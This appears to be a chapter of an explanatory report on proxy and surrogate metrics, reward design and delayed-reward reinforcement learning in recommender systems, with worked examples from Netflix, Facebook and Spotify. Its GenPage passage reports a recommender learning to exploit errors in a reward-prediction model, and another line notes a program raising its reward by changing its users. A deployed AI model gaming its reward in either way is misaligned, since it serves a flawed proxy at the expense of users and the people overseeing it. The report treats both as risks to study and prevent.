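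The advertising experiment at the radio service Pandora gave less encouraging results. For 21 months, it randomly varied how many advertisements listeners heard, so researchers could compare the true long-term effects with estimates from methods that don't use random assignment. As Sigerson and colleagues recount, these included methods that adjust for many recorded differences between listeners, follow the same people over time, or look for outside causes of variation in advertising. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

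Heavy listeners might hear more advertisements because they listen more, which could make advertising appear to increase loyalty. Whatever the cause at Pandora, the result matters for the surrogate index because an analyst who learns the index's weights from past records relies on the same kind of adjustment.

### Learning the weights from past experiments

A company that has run many long experiments can learn the weights from those instead. It treats each experiment as a data point, with an effect on the early measures and an effect on the delayed outcome, and estimates how the second varies with the first. Each experiment picks at random which customers get the change, so differences in their free time should not distort the comparison.

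Participants in the 2026 workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues broadly agreed that surrogates learned from experiments are preferable when a company has enough experiments. Many doubted that a media platform could ever account for all the hidden causes that link early and late engagement in ordinary records. But two organisations that use surrogates learned from records said these led to launch decisions that closely matched those based on long-term outcomes. A biased estimate can still rank options correctly, though it is a poor basis for deciding whether a benefit exceeds its cost.

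To learn an index from experiments, a company needs at least as many long experiments as the index has measures, and many companies have too few. The weights also apply only to changes similar to those tested. An index learned from notification experiments could be badly misleading for a change in ranking, and it may become outdated as the notifications change. One participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and day 60 and then sends a notification every seven days, which raises activity on day 7 but stops it from predicting activity on day 60.

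### When chance looks like a relationship

A large collection of experiments can produce wrong weights even if each one is perfectly randomised. Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, but in any one experiment, one group will have a few more keen shoppers than the other. Keen shoppers click more and buy more, so that group will appear to have gained on both measures. Statisticians call this correlated measurement error, and across hundreds of experiments it makes clicks and purchases seem to rise together even if none of the changes had any effect.

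Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show what an analyst is really measuring. Covariance describes how far two quantities move together, and the observed covariance has two parts:

observed covariance = covariance of the true effects + covariance due to chance

The part due to chance shrinks as experiments get larger. Suppose that a company's past changes mostly encouraged click-bait, so that each extra unit of clicks truly reduced purchases by 0.4 units. An analyst estimates this slope by dividing the covariance of the two effects by the variance of the effect on clicks. With invented figures for the chance part, the result depends heavily on the size of the experiments:

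| Users per experiment | Covariance (true + chance) | Variance (true + chance) | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.4 + 1.6 | 1 + 2 | +0.40 |
| 100,000 | −0.4 + 0.16 | 1 + 0.2 | −0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.4 + 0.016 | 1 + 0.02 | −0.38 |

With small experiments, the analyst would conclude that clicks are good for purchases. Running thousands more experiments of the same size would only make that wrong answer more precise. The analyst can see the problem by randomly reshuffling who belonged to which group in past experiments. The reshuffling removes any real effects, but the slope in the smallest experiments would be 1.6/2 = 0.8.

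The most direct remedy is to subtract the part due to chance. That part depends on how clicks and purchases vary together among individual users, so the company can estimate it accurately from its data on millions of users. For the smallest experiments, this gives (1.2 − 1.6)/(3 − 2) = −0.4, the correct slope. The calculation assumes that clicks and purchases are related in the same way among the users in every experiment.

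Where that assumption looks doubtful, analysts can use a jackknife, which compares each user's result with the average of all the other users in the same experiment. One user's luck is independent of the others' luck, so only the effect they have in common contributes. The jackknife requires heavy computation on individual data. Analysts can use less computation by splitting each experiment's users into two random halves and relating the effect on clicks in one half to the effect on purchases in the other. The halves have independent errors, so chance no longer pushes both measures in the same direction.

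Bibaut and colleagues also tried limited information maximum likelihood, which economists developed for a similar problem. In simulations, it gave more precise weights than subtraction when changes affected the outcome only through the surrogates, but it became badly biased when changes also affected the outcome in other ways. Subtraction remained accurate as long as those other effects were unrelated to the effects on the surrogates. In that case, the weights measure only the part of the long-term effect that passes through the surrogates.

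A team at Netflix compared a short-term and a long-term measure across 96 pairs of treatment and control groups. When they kept only one million users per experiment, the slope relating the two measures was about 50 per cent steeper than with 15 million. Subtracting the part of the covariance due to chance reduced its median error by about 63 per cent. The team had no independent measure of the true covariance, so they used the corrected figure from the full experiments as the benchmark. The comparison therefore tests how well the correction works on smaller samples, but it could not reveal a fault that affects the correction at every sample size.

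According to Sigerson and colleagues, a 2026 case study from Meta corrects for the same error by using past experiments as instruments to build a model that predicts the long-term effects of new ones. An instrument is something that shifts the early measure and has no other connection with the outcome. Random assignment in a past experiment qualifies if the change being tested affected the outcome only through the early measures. The model is regularised, meaning that its fitting procedure penalises large weights to make it less likely to fit noise.

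Companies can also avoid estimating causal weights by finding which decision rule would have produced the best long-term results in a set of past experiments, then testing that rule on experiments they left out. Netflix has used this approach too. The method answers the manager's question directly, but it still requires past experiments with trustworthy long-term results.

### Matching the measure to the size of the experiment

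Measures that respond quickly often predict long-term outcomes poorly, and those that track long-term outcomes closely are often noisy. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) finds this inverse relationship in practice. Which measure is better depends on the size of the experiment.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-term effect:

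quality = r / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the two measures, "noise" is the variance due to chance within an experiment, and "signal" is the variance in the true effect on the proxy between experiments. Suppose that in a small experiment, return rates have an r of 0.9 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 8, while clicks have an r of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.44. Return rates then have a quality of 0.30 and clicks 0.42, so clicks are the better guide. In an experiment 100 times larger, noise is a hundredth as large. Return rates then have a quality of 0.87 and clicks only 0.50, so return rates are the better guide.

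The researchers, all at Google, applied this to 307 A/B tests from a recommendation system. Their method chose a different mixture of three measures for each test according to its size, and achieved a quality of 0.30 on tests left out of the fitting, compared with 0.28 for an existing method and 0.26 for the best single measure. If effects are normally distributed around zero, the chance that a proxy's measured effect and the true long-term effect share a sign is:

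chance of the same sign = 1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π

A quality of 0.30 gives about 60 per cent, which is not much better than a coin toss. This is compatible with the workshop's view that clear reversals are uncommon, because most of these disagreements would involve effects too small to distinguish from zero. But it is a good reason not to infer much from the direction of a proxy that has barely moved.

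Sometimes the main outcome is available at the end of the test but too noisy to settle the matter. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes a weighted average of the two, where a "north star" is the outcome that the company ultimately cares about:

blended effect = a × effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × effect on the main outcome

The weight a falls as the experiment grows, because a larger experiment measures the main outcome more accurately. It is higher when past experiments link the proxy closely to the main outcome. Chou applied the method to 15 Netflix tests with 50 new versions, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the main outcome. About 60 per cent of the versions had a statistically significant effect on clicks, but only 25 per cent had one on plays. The best weights were:

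| Users per version | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million (the median) | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million | About 10% | About 90% |

Chou estimates that the blend would have produced higher expected gains in plays than either measure alone. Clicks alone also did better than plays alone at every size in the data, so a company that insists on the purer measure can make worse decisions. Correlated error had little effect here, since splitting the experiments gave nearly the same relationship between clicks and plays as the uncorrected data.

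Chou's simulations show the danger of relying on the proxy alone. When a new version had no effect on the main outcome, a rule that used only the main outcome approved it 5 per cent of the time, as designed. A rule that used only the proxy approved it more often, and its error rate increased with the size of the experiment. A larger experiment is better at detecting a real rise in clicks, and the rule approves the new version because of that rise even when it has no effect on plays. A mediocre proxy therefore becomes more dangerous as the number of users grows, unless the company also gives more weight to the main outcome.

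Blending would not help the retailer with its lamps, because it needs some measurement of the main outcome within the test.

### What practitioners rely on

The workshop's participants broadly agreed that an autosurrogate, an early value of the outcome itself, is hard to beat. A company that cares about daily users in six months can start with daily users this week, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. The Netflix study supports this view, as its predictions used only early values of the outcome. But participants mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the same decision as the long-term result, which is an easier standard to meet than predicting the size of the effect.

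They also identified cases where an autosurrogate works badly. Some outcomes have no early version. For example, a company can't count monthly users in a one-week test. Others, such as travel bookings, are too rare, so the company needs earlier signs that somebody intends to travel. Early revenue is a poor guide when a company can raise it in ways that reduce engagement, and a radically new product may not follow the pattern of old ones. The retailer's problem is another such case, so it is worth modelling returns and complaints.

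Participants preferred simple indices even when a complicated one might predict better. Managers want to know why an index moved, and they lose trust in it if nobody can tell them. With a two-weight index like the retailer's, an analyst can point to the extra returns as the reason. A model with 200 inputs may account for more hidden causes, but a manager who can't follow it may ignore it or accept it uncritically.

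Precision creates a similar problem. An estimate based on an index usually has a much narrower margin of error than one based on the long-term outcome, because the index removes so much ordinary variation. But that margin doesn't account for the chance that the assumptions are false. If a later result contradicts a confident forecast, the company may stop trusting even reliable forecasts.

The participants agreed that a company cannot validate any surrogate without running some long experiments. A few are enough for a basic check, though learning weights takes many more. Even a check can be inconclusive. Sigerson and colleagues cite research in which decisions based on a surrogate index produced similar results to decisions based on the long-term outcome, but the test had little power to detect a difference. The retailer could sensibly start by keeping two or three product changes in a controlled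 test for a full year and comparing the actual margins with those the index predicted in the second week.

### Changes that stay in place

Surrogacy is most plausible for a treatment that happens once. When people finish a job-training programme, for example, their early employment may already reflect what they gained from it. Most product changes, however, are permanent. A customer who receives faster delivery in January also receives it in June, and the June delivery can affect her loyalty in ways that her January behaviour did not capture. The change therefore continues to affect the delayed outcome after the company has recorded the surrogates, which violates the surrogacy assumption.

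The resulting error can be large. Suppose half of the retailer's customers are active. Each month, 90 per cent of active customers stay active and 10 per cent of inactive ones return, so the active share remains at 50 per cent. Faster delivery raises the monthly proportion who stay active from 90 to 92 per cent. After a one-month test, 51 per cent of customers with faster delivery are active, a gain of one percentage point.

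In the past records, a customer who is active after one month is only 0.8¹¹, or about 8.6 percentage points, more likely to be active after twelve than one who is not, because customers come and go. A surrogate index built from these records would turn a one-point gain after a month into a predicted gain of less than 0.1 points after twelve. That would be right if the retailer withdrew faster delivery after a month. If it keeps the service, the gain accumulates, and about 55 per cent of customers are active by the twelfth month. The true effect is then 5 points, more than 50 times the index's prediction. The autosurrogate's prediction of one point is also much too low.

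Analysts can do better by modelling the change's continuing effect. Sigerson and colleagues point to methods that assume a Markov structure, in which a customer's present state contains everything relevant to predicting her next one. In this example, the analyst would estimate the new monthly rate of 92 per cent from the test and apply it twelve times, which gives the correct answer. The method assumes that the rate stays at 92 per cent. If customers soon come to expect faster delivery and the rate falls back to 90, the forecast will be too high, and the analyst cannot tell from a one-month test whether that will happen.

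## Weights, constraints and hand-designed rewards

A ranking program has to give each product a single number, even when the company has separate predictions of profit, returns and complaints. The company therefore has to decide how much profit it would give up to have fewer returns or complaints. It can combine the predictions in a weighted sum, or maximise profit while keeping returns or complaints below a limit.

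A weighted sum has this form:

score = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Each y is a predicted outcome, and each w is the weight on one unit of that outcome. Unwanted outcomes have negative weights. If profit in pounds has a weight of 1, every other weight is a price in pounds for one unit of its outcome.

Suppose the retailer has room for one more lamp and treats complaints as a sign of long-run damage to its brand. It scores each lamp as profit − w × complaints, where w is the cost it assigns to one complaint. The figures are invented:

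| Lamp | Monthly profit | Monthly complaints | Score if w = £0 | Score if w = £10 | Score if w = £25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 500 | −250 |
| B | £800 | 20 | 800 | 600 | 300 |
| C | £500 | 5 | 500 | 450 | 375 |

Lamps A and B tie when 1,000 − 50w = 800 − 20w, which gives w = £6.67. B and C tie at £20. Two managers who put the cost of a complaint at £8 and £18 would therefore both choose B. If their figures were £5 and £8, the first would choose A and the second B.

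### Limits and the prices they imply

The retailer could instead set a limit:

maximise P(x) subject to C(x) ≤ L

Here x is the choice of lamps, P is profit, C is the number of complaints and L is the most complaints the company will accept. Suppose the retailer can show different lamps to different visitors. With a limit of 35 complaints, it earns the most, £900, by showing A to half of them and B to the rest. To meet a limit of 34, it has to move a thirtieth of its visitors from A to B, which reduces profit by £6.67. This amount, the constraint's implied price, equals the weight at which A and B tie.

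To get below 20 complaints, the retailer has to replace B with C, which costs £20 for each further complaint avoided. A limit above 50 costs nothing because it changes nothing. A manager who asks for "no more than ten complaints" is therefore agreeing to pay £20 to avoid the last one, and an analyst should tell her so before she commits.

Weights and limits behave differently when conditions change. If profits on all three lamps double before Christmas, a fixed weight of £10 gives A a score of 1,500 and B a score of 1,400, so the program switches to A and complaints rise from 20 to 50. With a limit of 20, the program stays with B. A limit is therefore better for something like safety, where managers don't want higher profits to justify more harm.

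A limit can also select an option that no weight would. For example, a lamp D with a profit of £560 and 12 complaints is the best choice if the retailer can stock only one lamp and accepts at most 12 complaints. In the weighted sum, D beats C only when w is below £8.57 and beats B only when w is above £30, so D never comes first.

Even a heavy penalty may not act as a limit. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, states that Facebook cut the scores of posts it considered harmful by 50 to 90 per cent. Scores had no maximum, so the cut made little difference to the highest-scoring posts. A post with 10,000 points would still have 1,000 after the largest cut, which might be enough to keep it at the top of the feed.

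### Where weights come from

Managers' judgement is the quickest source of weights. From 2017, Facebook counted an emoji reaction as five likes, according to internal documents reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). According to Nieman Lab (2021), the company reasoned that a reaction takes an extra step and so shows stronger emotion. This is a sensible argument that the feeling is strong, but not that it is favourable. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes an employee's warning about a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the emphasis on anger in such coverage, because all five new reactions, including "love", received the same weight.

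Companies can also survey users to help set weights. Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and Facebook adjusted its weights on relationships accordingly. But a company that writes the questions has some control over the answers. Participants in the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues pointed out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

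Analysts can estimate weights from links between early behaviour and later results, with the difficulties described in the previous section. Google's *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* describes how researchers looked for behaviours that predicted more frequent visits five months later, among people who started out visiting equally often, and then used those behaviours as terms in a reward. Participants at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop saw no consensus on the best method, but they did find that the engagements that matter most for retention tend to take more time, effort or intention. For example, a long comment is usually a better sign than a short one, and a follow is a better sign than a passing click.

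The other main way to set weights is trial and error, in which a company picks some weights, runs an A/B test and adjusts them. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) automates this search by treating the weights as actions that a program chooses to maximise a long-term result, such as retention.

### Reward engineering at Netflix

Netflix designs its rewards by trial and error and has described the process in unusual detail. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) call retention the company's "north star" but consider it impractical to optimise retention alone. They want a reward that is sensitive to individual recommendations. A renewal is a single response to everything a member has seen since the last payment, so it gives very little information about whether one film was a good suggestion.

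Netflix therefore uses a proxy reward, calculated from what a member does with each recommended title:

r(user, item) = f(play, complete, thumb)

People design the formula f. Its inputs record whether the member started the title, finished it and gave it a thumbs-up, and can also include whether they skipped it or added it to a list. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, which risks promoting click-bait.

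*GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of rewards from a system that builds the whole Netflix homepage. A series binge-watched in one night earns a higher reward than a film watched for ten minutes. An abandoned title earns a negative reward, and the reward for the page is the sum of the rewards for all the titles shown.

Binge-watching is a doubtful sign of satisfaction. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues described earlier, people may keep watching after they would rather have stopped. *GenRec*, a paper by Netflix staff, warns that a recommender trained on raw viewing records might favour binge-watching over discovery, which is one reason its designers reward exploration. They also use rewards to balance films, games, live events and podcasts for business reasons. Part of the final reward therefore reflects what Netflix wants to promote, whether or not it makes members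 more satisfied.

Pan and colleagues describe reward engineering as a four-stage cycle. To take an invented example, a team might hypothesise that people who finish a documentary series over a month enjoyed it as much as people who finished it in a weekend. The team then defines a new reward that gives both groups the same score, and trains a new recommender on past data to maximise that reward. Finally, the team compares the new recommender with the current one in an A/B test and uses the result to decide what to try next.

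Some of the feedback arrives too late for training. A member may watch a few minutes of a show on the first day and take several weeks to finish it. If Netflix waited, its recommender would become outdated and would be especially poor at recommending new titles. It therefore predicts the missing feedback from what the member has done so far. Suppose that the reward is:

reward = play + 3 × complete + 2 × thumbs-up

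On the first day, the member has pressed play, and a model estimates a 40 per cent chance that she will finish the series and a 10 per cent chance that she will give it a thumbs-up. The reward is 1 + 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.4. A week later she has watched most of the series, and the estimates have risen to 90 and 20 per cent, which raises the reward to 4.1.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this reward still depends only on observed behaviour, because the predictions are based on that behaviour. They argue that the extra step is worthwhile because people can reason more easily about a simple formula for completions and thumbs-up than about a complex one for early viewing patterns. The step can also help correct for biases in who gives feedback.

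Netflix often finds that a technically better model earns more proxy reward in offline tests but produces flat or even negative results with real members. Pan and colleagues usually attribute this to a reward that is not fully aligned with long-term satisfaction, and one of their remedies is to refine the reward until the A/B test turns positive. However, repeated testing can produce a positive result by chance. If a team tests 20 rewards that make no real difference, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Repeating the winning test on new users would guard against this.

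Wang and colleagues report that a version of GenPage trained on these rewards raised Netflix's main engagement metric, which the company uses for launch decisions, by 0.24 per cent. The gain was among Netflix's largest from an algorithm in recent years. The result is good evidence that the system increased engagement, but it does not show that members were more satisfied months later.

An experimental version learns from the reward for the whole page. Since no member has seen most of the pages it could generate, a separate model predicts their rewards. The system can learn to exploit errors in those predictions, a problem researchers call reward hacking, so the team penalises it for moving too far from familiar kinds of page. In offline tests this version produced more varied homepages, although the reward had no term for variety. Designers may therefore not need a separate term for every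 quality they want, if the reward covers enough of what a person sees.

### Terms for quality

Most large platforms add quality scores to their ranking formulas. An item's quality score is the same for every user and may come from paid raters, a model trained on their ratings or a fixed rule. For example, Cunningham and colleagues mention that LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice", and that Google employs raters to assess search results using written guidelines.

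Platforms have reasons besides retention to add such terms, including pressure from advertisers and regulators. Because items of higher quality often have lower predicted engagement, a heavier weight on quality tends to reduce activity at first. In the long experiments at YouTube and Facebook described earlier, the drop was about half a per cent or less, and it later turned into a gain.

*Ranking by engagement* (2023) argues that platforms' leaders care most about long-run retention and would sacrifice substantial engagement to increase it, and that they would even accept a substantial short-term fall in daily users if they were confident of a long-term rise.

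Survey answers can supply another term. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predictions of whether people would call political posts "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said they used surveys about individual items, though a Knight-Georgetown Institute commentary calls the practice "far from pervasive" across the industry. The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which is a reason to give such a term a modest weight.

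### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change its News Feed to encourage interaction between friends and family. He said the aim was to strengthen people's relationships and improve their well-being, and he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation of internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

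The company measured success with a points system:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

It then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Tests in August 2018 showed that time spent had fallen, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments had slowed, and the number of daily users had mostly improved. According to one memo, users found content from close connections more meaningful. But in Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had decreased. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test from the same year in which the change raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5 per cent. The same change made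 no detectable difference to general well-being in the survey of 100,000 people described earlier.

People who produced posts gave the clearest warnings. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent. Company data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshared material amplified angry voices, and that misinformation was unusually common among reshares. These are internal judgements and a party's account of itself, so they are stronger evidence of how the incentive worked than of its effect on politics.

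Facebook disputed the broader accusations. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that a team at the company worked to limit this. Canal Meio quoted another spokesman, Drew Pusateri, as saying that Facebook had tested several versions and done significant research before launch.

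In spring 2020 Facebook changed how it ranked posts about civic matters and health. It reduced the part of the formula that promoted posts people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that this helped limit false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed to Mark Zuckerberg that the company apply the change more widely. According to her memo on their meeting, his view was "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", where MSI stands for meaningful social interactions. In 2021 the company went further for political posts and stopped using predicted comments or shares to promote them.

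### Whether the aim, the proxies or the weights failed

The proxies failed most clearly. For example, suppose two posts each have 40 likes and 30 significant comments. In one, friends congratulate a couple on their new baby, and in the other, cousins insult each other over an election. Before any multipliers, both earn 40 + 30 × 30 = 940 points, and they would tie under any weights because their counts are identical. The multipliers would lower the score of a quarrel among strangers, but not of one within a family.

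The weights made the damage worse. A pleasant post with 200 likes and 5 comments earns 350 points, and it would outrank the quarrel only if Facebook cut the weight on a comment from 30 to below 6.4, but that would also demote the news of the baby. Removing the weight for political posts alone was a better fix, because politics was a recognisable category in which comments were an especially poor sign of a meaningful interaction. The original weights may have helped to keep people using Facebook, since they favoured interactions that take effort, which is broadly consistent with what the workshop's participants said about retention.

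In 2018, Facebook could justify the new formula as a way both to improve well-being and to reverse the decline in interaction, but Stepanov's proposal forced a choice between reducing harmful content and protecting the interaction count. Zuckerberg's condition limited how far the count could fall, so it allowed only reductions in harm that barely lowered interaction. Facebook had also made interaction with friends and family the goal of its product managers. A proposal to correct the ranking formula therefore had to pass a test based on interaction, the quantity that had caused the problem.

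More testing before launch would probably not have revealed the problem with publishers. An A/B test changes what some users see, but a political party writes the same posts for everyone. The party had little reason to write differently until Facebook changed the feed for most of its users. Once the party began writing angrier posts, people in both test groups could see them, so comparing the groups would miss much of the effect.

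## Learning from rewards that arrive late

The retailer's weighted formula relies on outcomes that somebody has already learned to predict. A program can also learn by trial and error which choices turn out well, but this is much harder when the results take weeks to arrive.

The simplest version of this task is a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options and observes a reward only for the option it picked. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines has to put money into each one to find out which pays best. If the retailer can show one of three lamps at the top of its home page, the program picks a lamp for each visitor and observes only whether that lamp sells. It has to show unfamiliar lamps often enough to learn about them, while mostly showing the one that has sold best so far.

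A basic bandit program assumes that today's choice doesn't affect how well tomorrow's choices will work. Reinforcement learning drops this assumption. The program observes a state (a description of the current situation), takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state that may depend on the action. Its rule for picking an action in each state is called a policy. Reinforcement learning can therefore account for a pushy email that annoys a customer and makes later emails less effective. But a program that accounts for such effects may also learn to increase its reward by changing its users.

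### Values and discounting

A reinforcement learning program usually tries to maximise the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is the discount factor. The value function V(s) is the average of G when the program starts in state s and follows a given policy. The value of taking action a first, and following the policy afterwards, is:

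Q(s, a) = average immediate reward + γ × average V(next state)

Suppose that a contented customer earns the retailer £1 a week and an annoyed one 20p, and that annoyed customers stay annoyed (the figures are invented). With a weekly discount factor of 0.9 and only ordinary emails, which annoy nobody, a contented customer has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = £10 and an annoyed one £2. A pushy email earns an extra 50p this week but has a 10 per cent chance of annoying its recipient. If the retailer sends only ordinary emails afterwards, the two choices are worth:

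ordinary email: 1 + 0.9 × 10 = £10.00

pushy email: 1.50 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) = £9.78

The ordinary email is better. But with a discount factor of 0.5, the ordinary email is worth £2.00 and the pushy one £2.42, so the program would send the pushy one. In both cases, the program can choose this week's email without waiting to see what the customer does, as long as it has good estimates of what contented and annoyed customers are worth.

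The discount factor can make a distant cost almost disappear. With daily steps, a later reward or cost keeps this much of its weight:

| Daily discount factor | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 93% | 74% | 55% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 97% | 94% |

A promotion that earns £5 today and loses £20 of orders in 60 days has a discounted value of £4.96 with a daily discount factor of 0.9, and −£5.94 with a factor of 0.99.

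The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, note that two earlier papers used factors of 0.4 and 0.9 in problems where each recommendation was one step. At 0.9, a reward 44 recommendations away has only 1 per cent of its full weight, and somebody who sees 30 recommendations a day reaches that point on the second day. To give an outcome 60 days away 55 per cent of its weight at the same daily rate, the factor for each recommendation would have to be about 0.9997.

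The discount factor can also represent the chance that a user is still there. If a customer has a 1 per cent chance of leaving for good each day, whatever the company does, maximising her total reward until she leaves is the same as using a daily factor of 0.99. Managers can therefore base the factor on how long customers usually stay instead of guessing.

### Waiting, crediting and detecting

A high discount factor makes the program give weight to distant results, but the program still has to learn what those results are. One obstacle is the wait, as it was with the retailer's ninety-day returns. Spotify, for example, measures how often people return to a podcast in the 60 days after they discover it, and many new podcasts come out before those 60 days are over.

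The program must also decide which action deserves the credit, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose someone still listens to a podcast two months after finding it. The app recommended it on the first day, showed it again on the tenth and included an episode in a playlist on the twentieth. The first recommendation might have achieved little without the reminders. Reinforcement learning handles this by comparing an action's value with that of the action the existing system would have taken. If recommending this podcast leads to an average of five days of listening, and the existing system's choice leads to four, the recommendation gets credit for one day. This comparison takes the later reminders as given, although at Spotify separate teams may control them.

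Even with plenty of time and a sound rule for assigning credit, the effect of one action may be too small to detect. Maystre and colleagues give an example in which each user sees 30 recommendations a day for an average of 60 days. One item holds people's attention a tenth of a standard deviation longer than the others, and no recommendation has any later effect. A program that measures only the immediate response to each recommendation needs about 30,000 users with similar tastes to identify that item reliably. A program that credits each recommendation with everything the user does afterwards needs 30 × 60 = 1,800 times as many, or more than 50 million. Both would eventually reach the same answer, but activity unrelated to the recommendation makes the second far slower.

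### Chocolate and kale

The problem is worse when a recommendation does have a later effect, but through something that changes slowly. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) models a user who receives two kinds of recommendation. "Choc" is immediately appealing but lowers her satisfaction with the service, while "Kale" is less appealing but raises it. The program can measure her engagement with each item but can't observe her satisfaction directly.

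Her satisfaction depends on a running score p. Each Kale adds 1 to the score and each Choc subtracts 1, while the influence of older recommendations fades:

new p = 0.9p + 1 after Kale, or 0.9p − 1 after Choc

satisfaction = 1/(1 + e^(−0.25p))

In the researchers' simulations, her average engagement is set to 8 times her satisfaction for Choc and 2 times her satisfaction for Kale.

At a satisfaction of 0.5, Choc earns 4 and Kale earns 1, so a program that looks only at the next response always picks Choc. Satisfaction then falls to about 0.08, and the program ends up earning 0.6 per recommendation. Always picking Kale raises satisfaction to 0.92 and earns about 1.8. Alternating between them earns about 2.6. Mladenov and colleagues find that the best policy recommends Kale when satisfaction is below a certain level and Choc when it is above that level.

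A program has difficulty learning this because a single recommendation barely changes the total. Suppose that satisfaction starts at 0.5, the discount factor is 0.95, and the program picks at random between Choc and Kale after its opening choice. The model's equations give these approximate discounted totals:

| Opening choice | Chosen once | Chosen five times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Choc | 49.5 | 46.7 |
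| Kale | 50.5 | 50.5 |

A single Choc recommendation immediately earns 3 more than Kale but loses almost 4 over the many recommendations that follow. The net difference is only about 1 in 50, so a small error in estimating the user's satisfaction can hide it. When Mladenov and colleagues added such errors, the estimated values of Choc and Kale became practically indistinguishable at most levels of satisfaction, and the program learned very poor policies. They suggest that on real services a policy's effects may extend over 10,000 to 100,000 interactions.

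The paper's remedy is to make the program repeat the same kind of recommendation several times before it can change. In the table, choosing the same kind five times in a row makes the gap about four times as large, and so easier to detect. The paper also proposes a more flexible version, which adds an artificial penalty whenever the program switches.

In simulations, repeating each choice three or five times improved results by a factor of up to almost two. The switching penalty helped less, and too large a penalty did more harm than good. Repetition prevents the program from responding at once if the user's situation changes. The researchers prove that the possible loss grows with the number of repeats and with how quickly the values change, so the method suits outcomes that change slowly. They tested it only on simulated users and told the program in advance which items were Choc and which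 were Kale, which a real service would have to find out first.

### Spotify's model of listening habits

Maystre and colleagues addressed the problems of credit and noise at Spotify by predicting a narrower outcome. Instead of linking each recommendation to a person's total use of the app, they ask whether she will form a habit of listening to one particular podcast. For a podcast she has never tried, the system calculates:

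score = chance that she tries it if shown × (1 + expected number of days she returns in the next 59)

The researchers call these two parts clickiness and stickiness. Suppose a listener has a 10 per cent chance of trying a celebrity interview show and would return to it on two more days. She has a 6 per cent chance of trying a history show but would return to it on nine. Counting the first day, the interview show scores 0.10 × 3 = 0.3 and the history show 0.06 × 10 = 0.6. Spotify's system would therefore recommend the history show, whereas a system that maximised clicks would recommend the interview show.

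An existing model estimates the chance that the listener will try each podcast. The researchers trained the stickiness model on everyone who had discovered the podcast anywhere in the app at least 60 days earlier. This gave them much more data than recommendations in one part of the screen would have, and they didn't have to connect each recommendation with two months of unrelated activity.

The method is simpler because it assumes that many possible effects don't exist. It treats the total benefit as the sum of a person's listening to separate podcasts, and assumes that recommending one podcast does not affect how much she listens to the others. This assumption would be wrong if the history show replaced another podcast in her morning commute, or if a poor recommendation made her close the app. The method also assumes that a recommendation affects her later listening to a podcast only through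 whether she listens to it now, which resembles the surrogacy assumption behind the surrogate index. This second assumption would be wrong if people who search for a podcast become more loyal to it than people who tap on a banner.

In a live experiment, Spotify tested whether predictions trained on data from the whole app would hold for people who discovered a podcast through a banner. The predictions of how often these people would return closely matched what they did.

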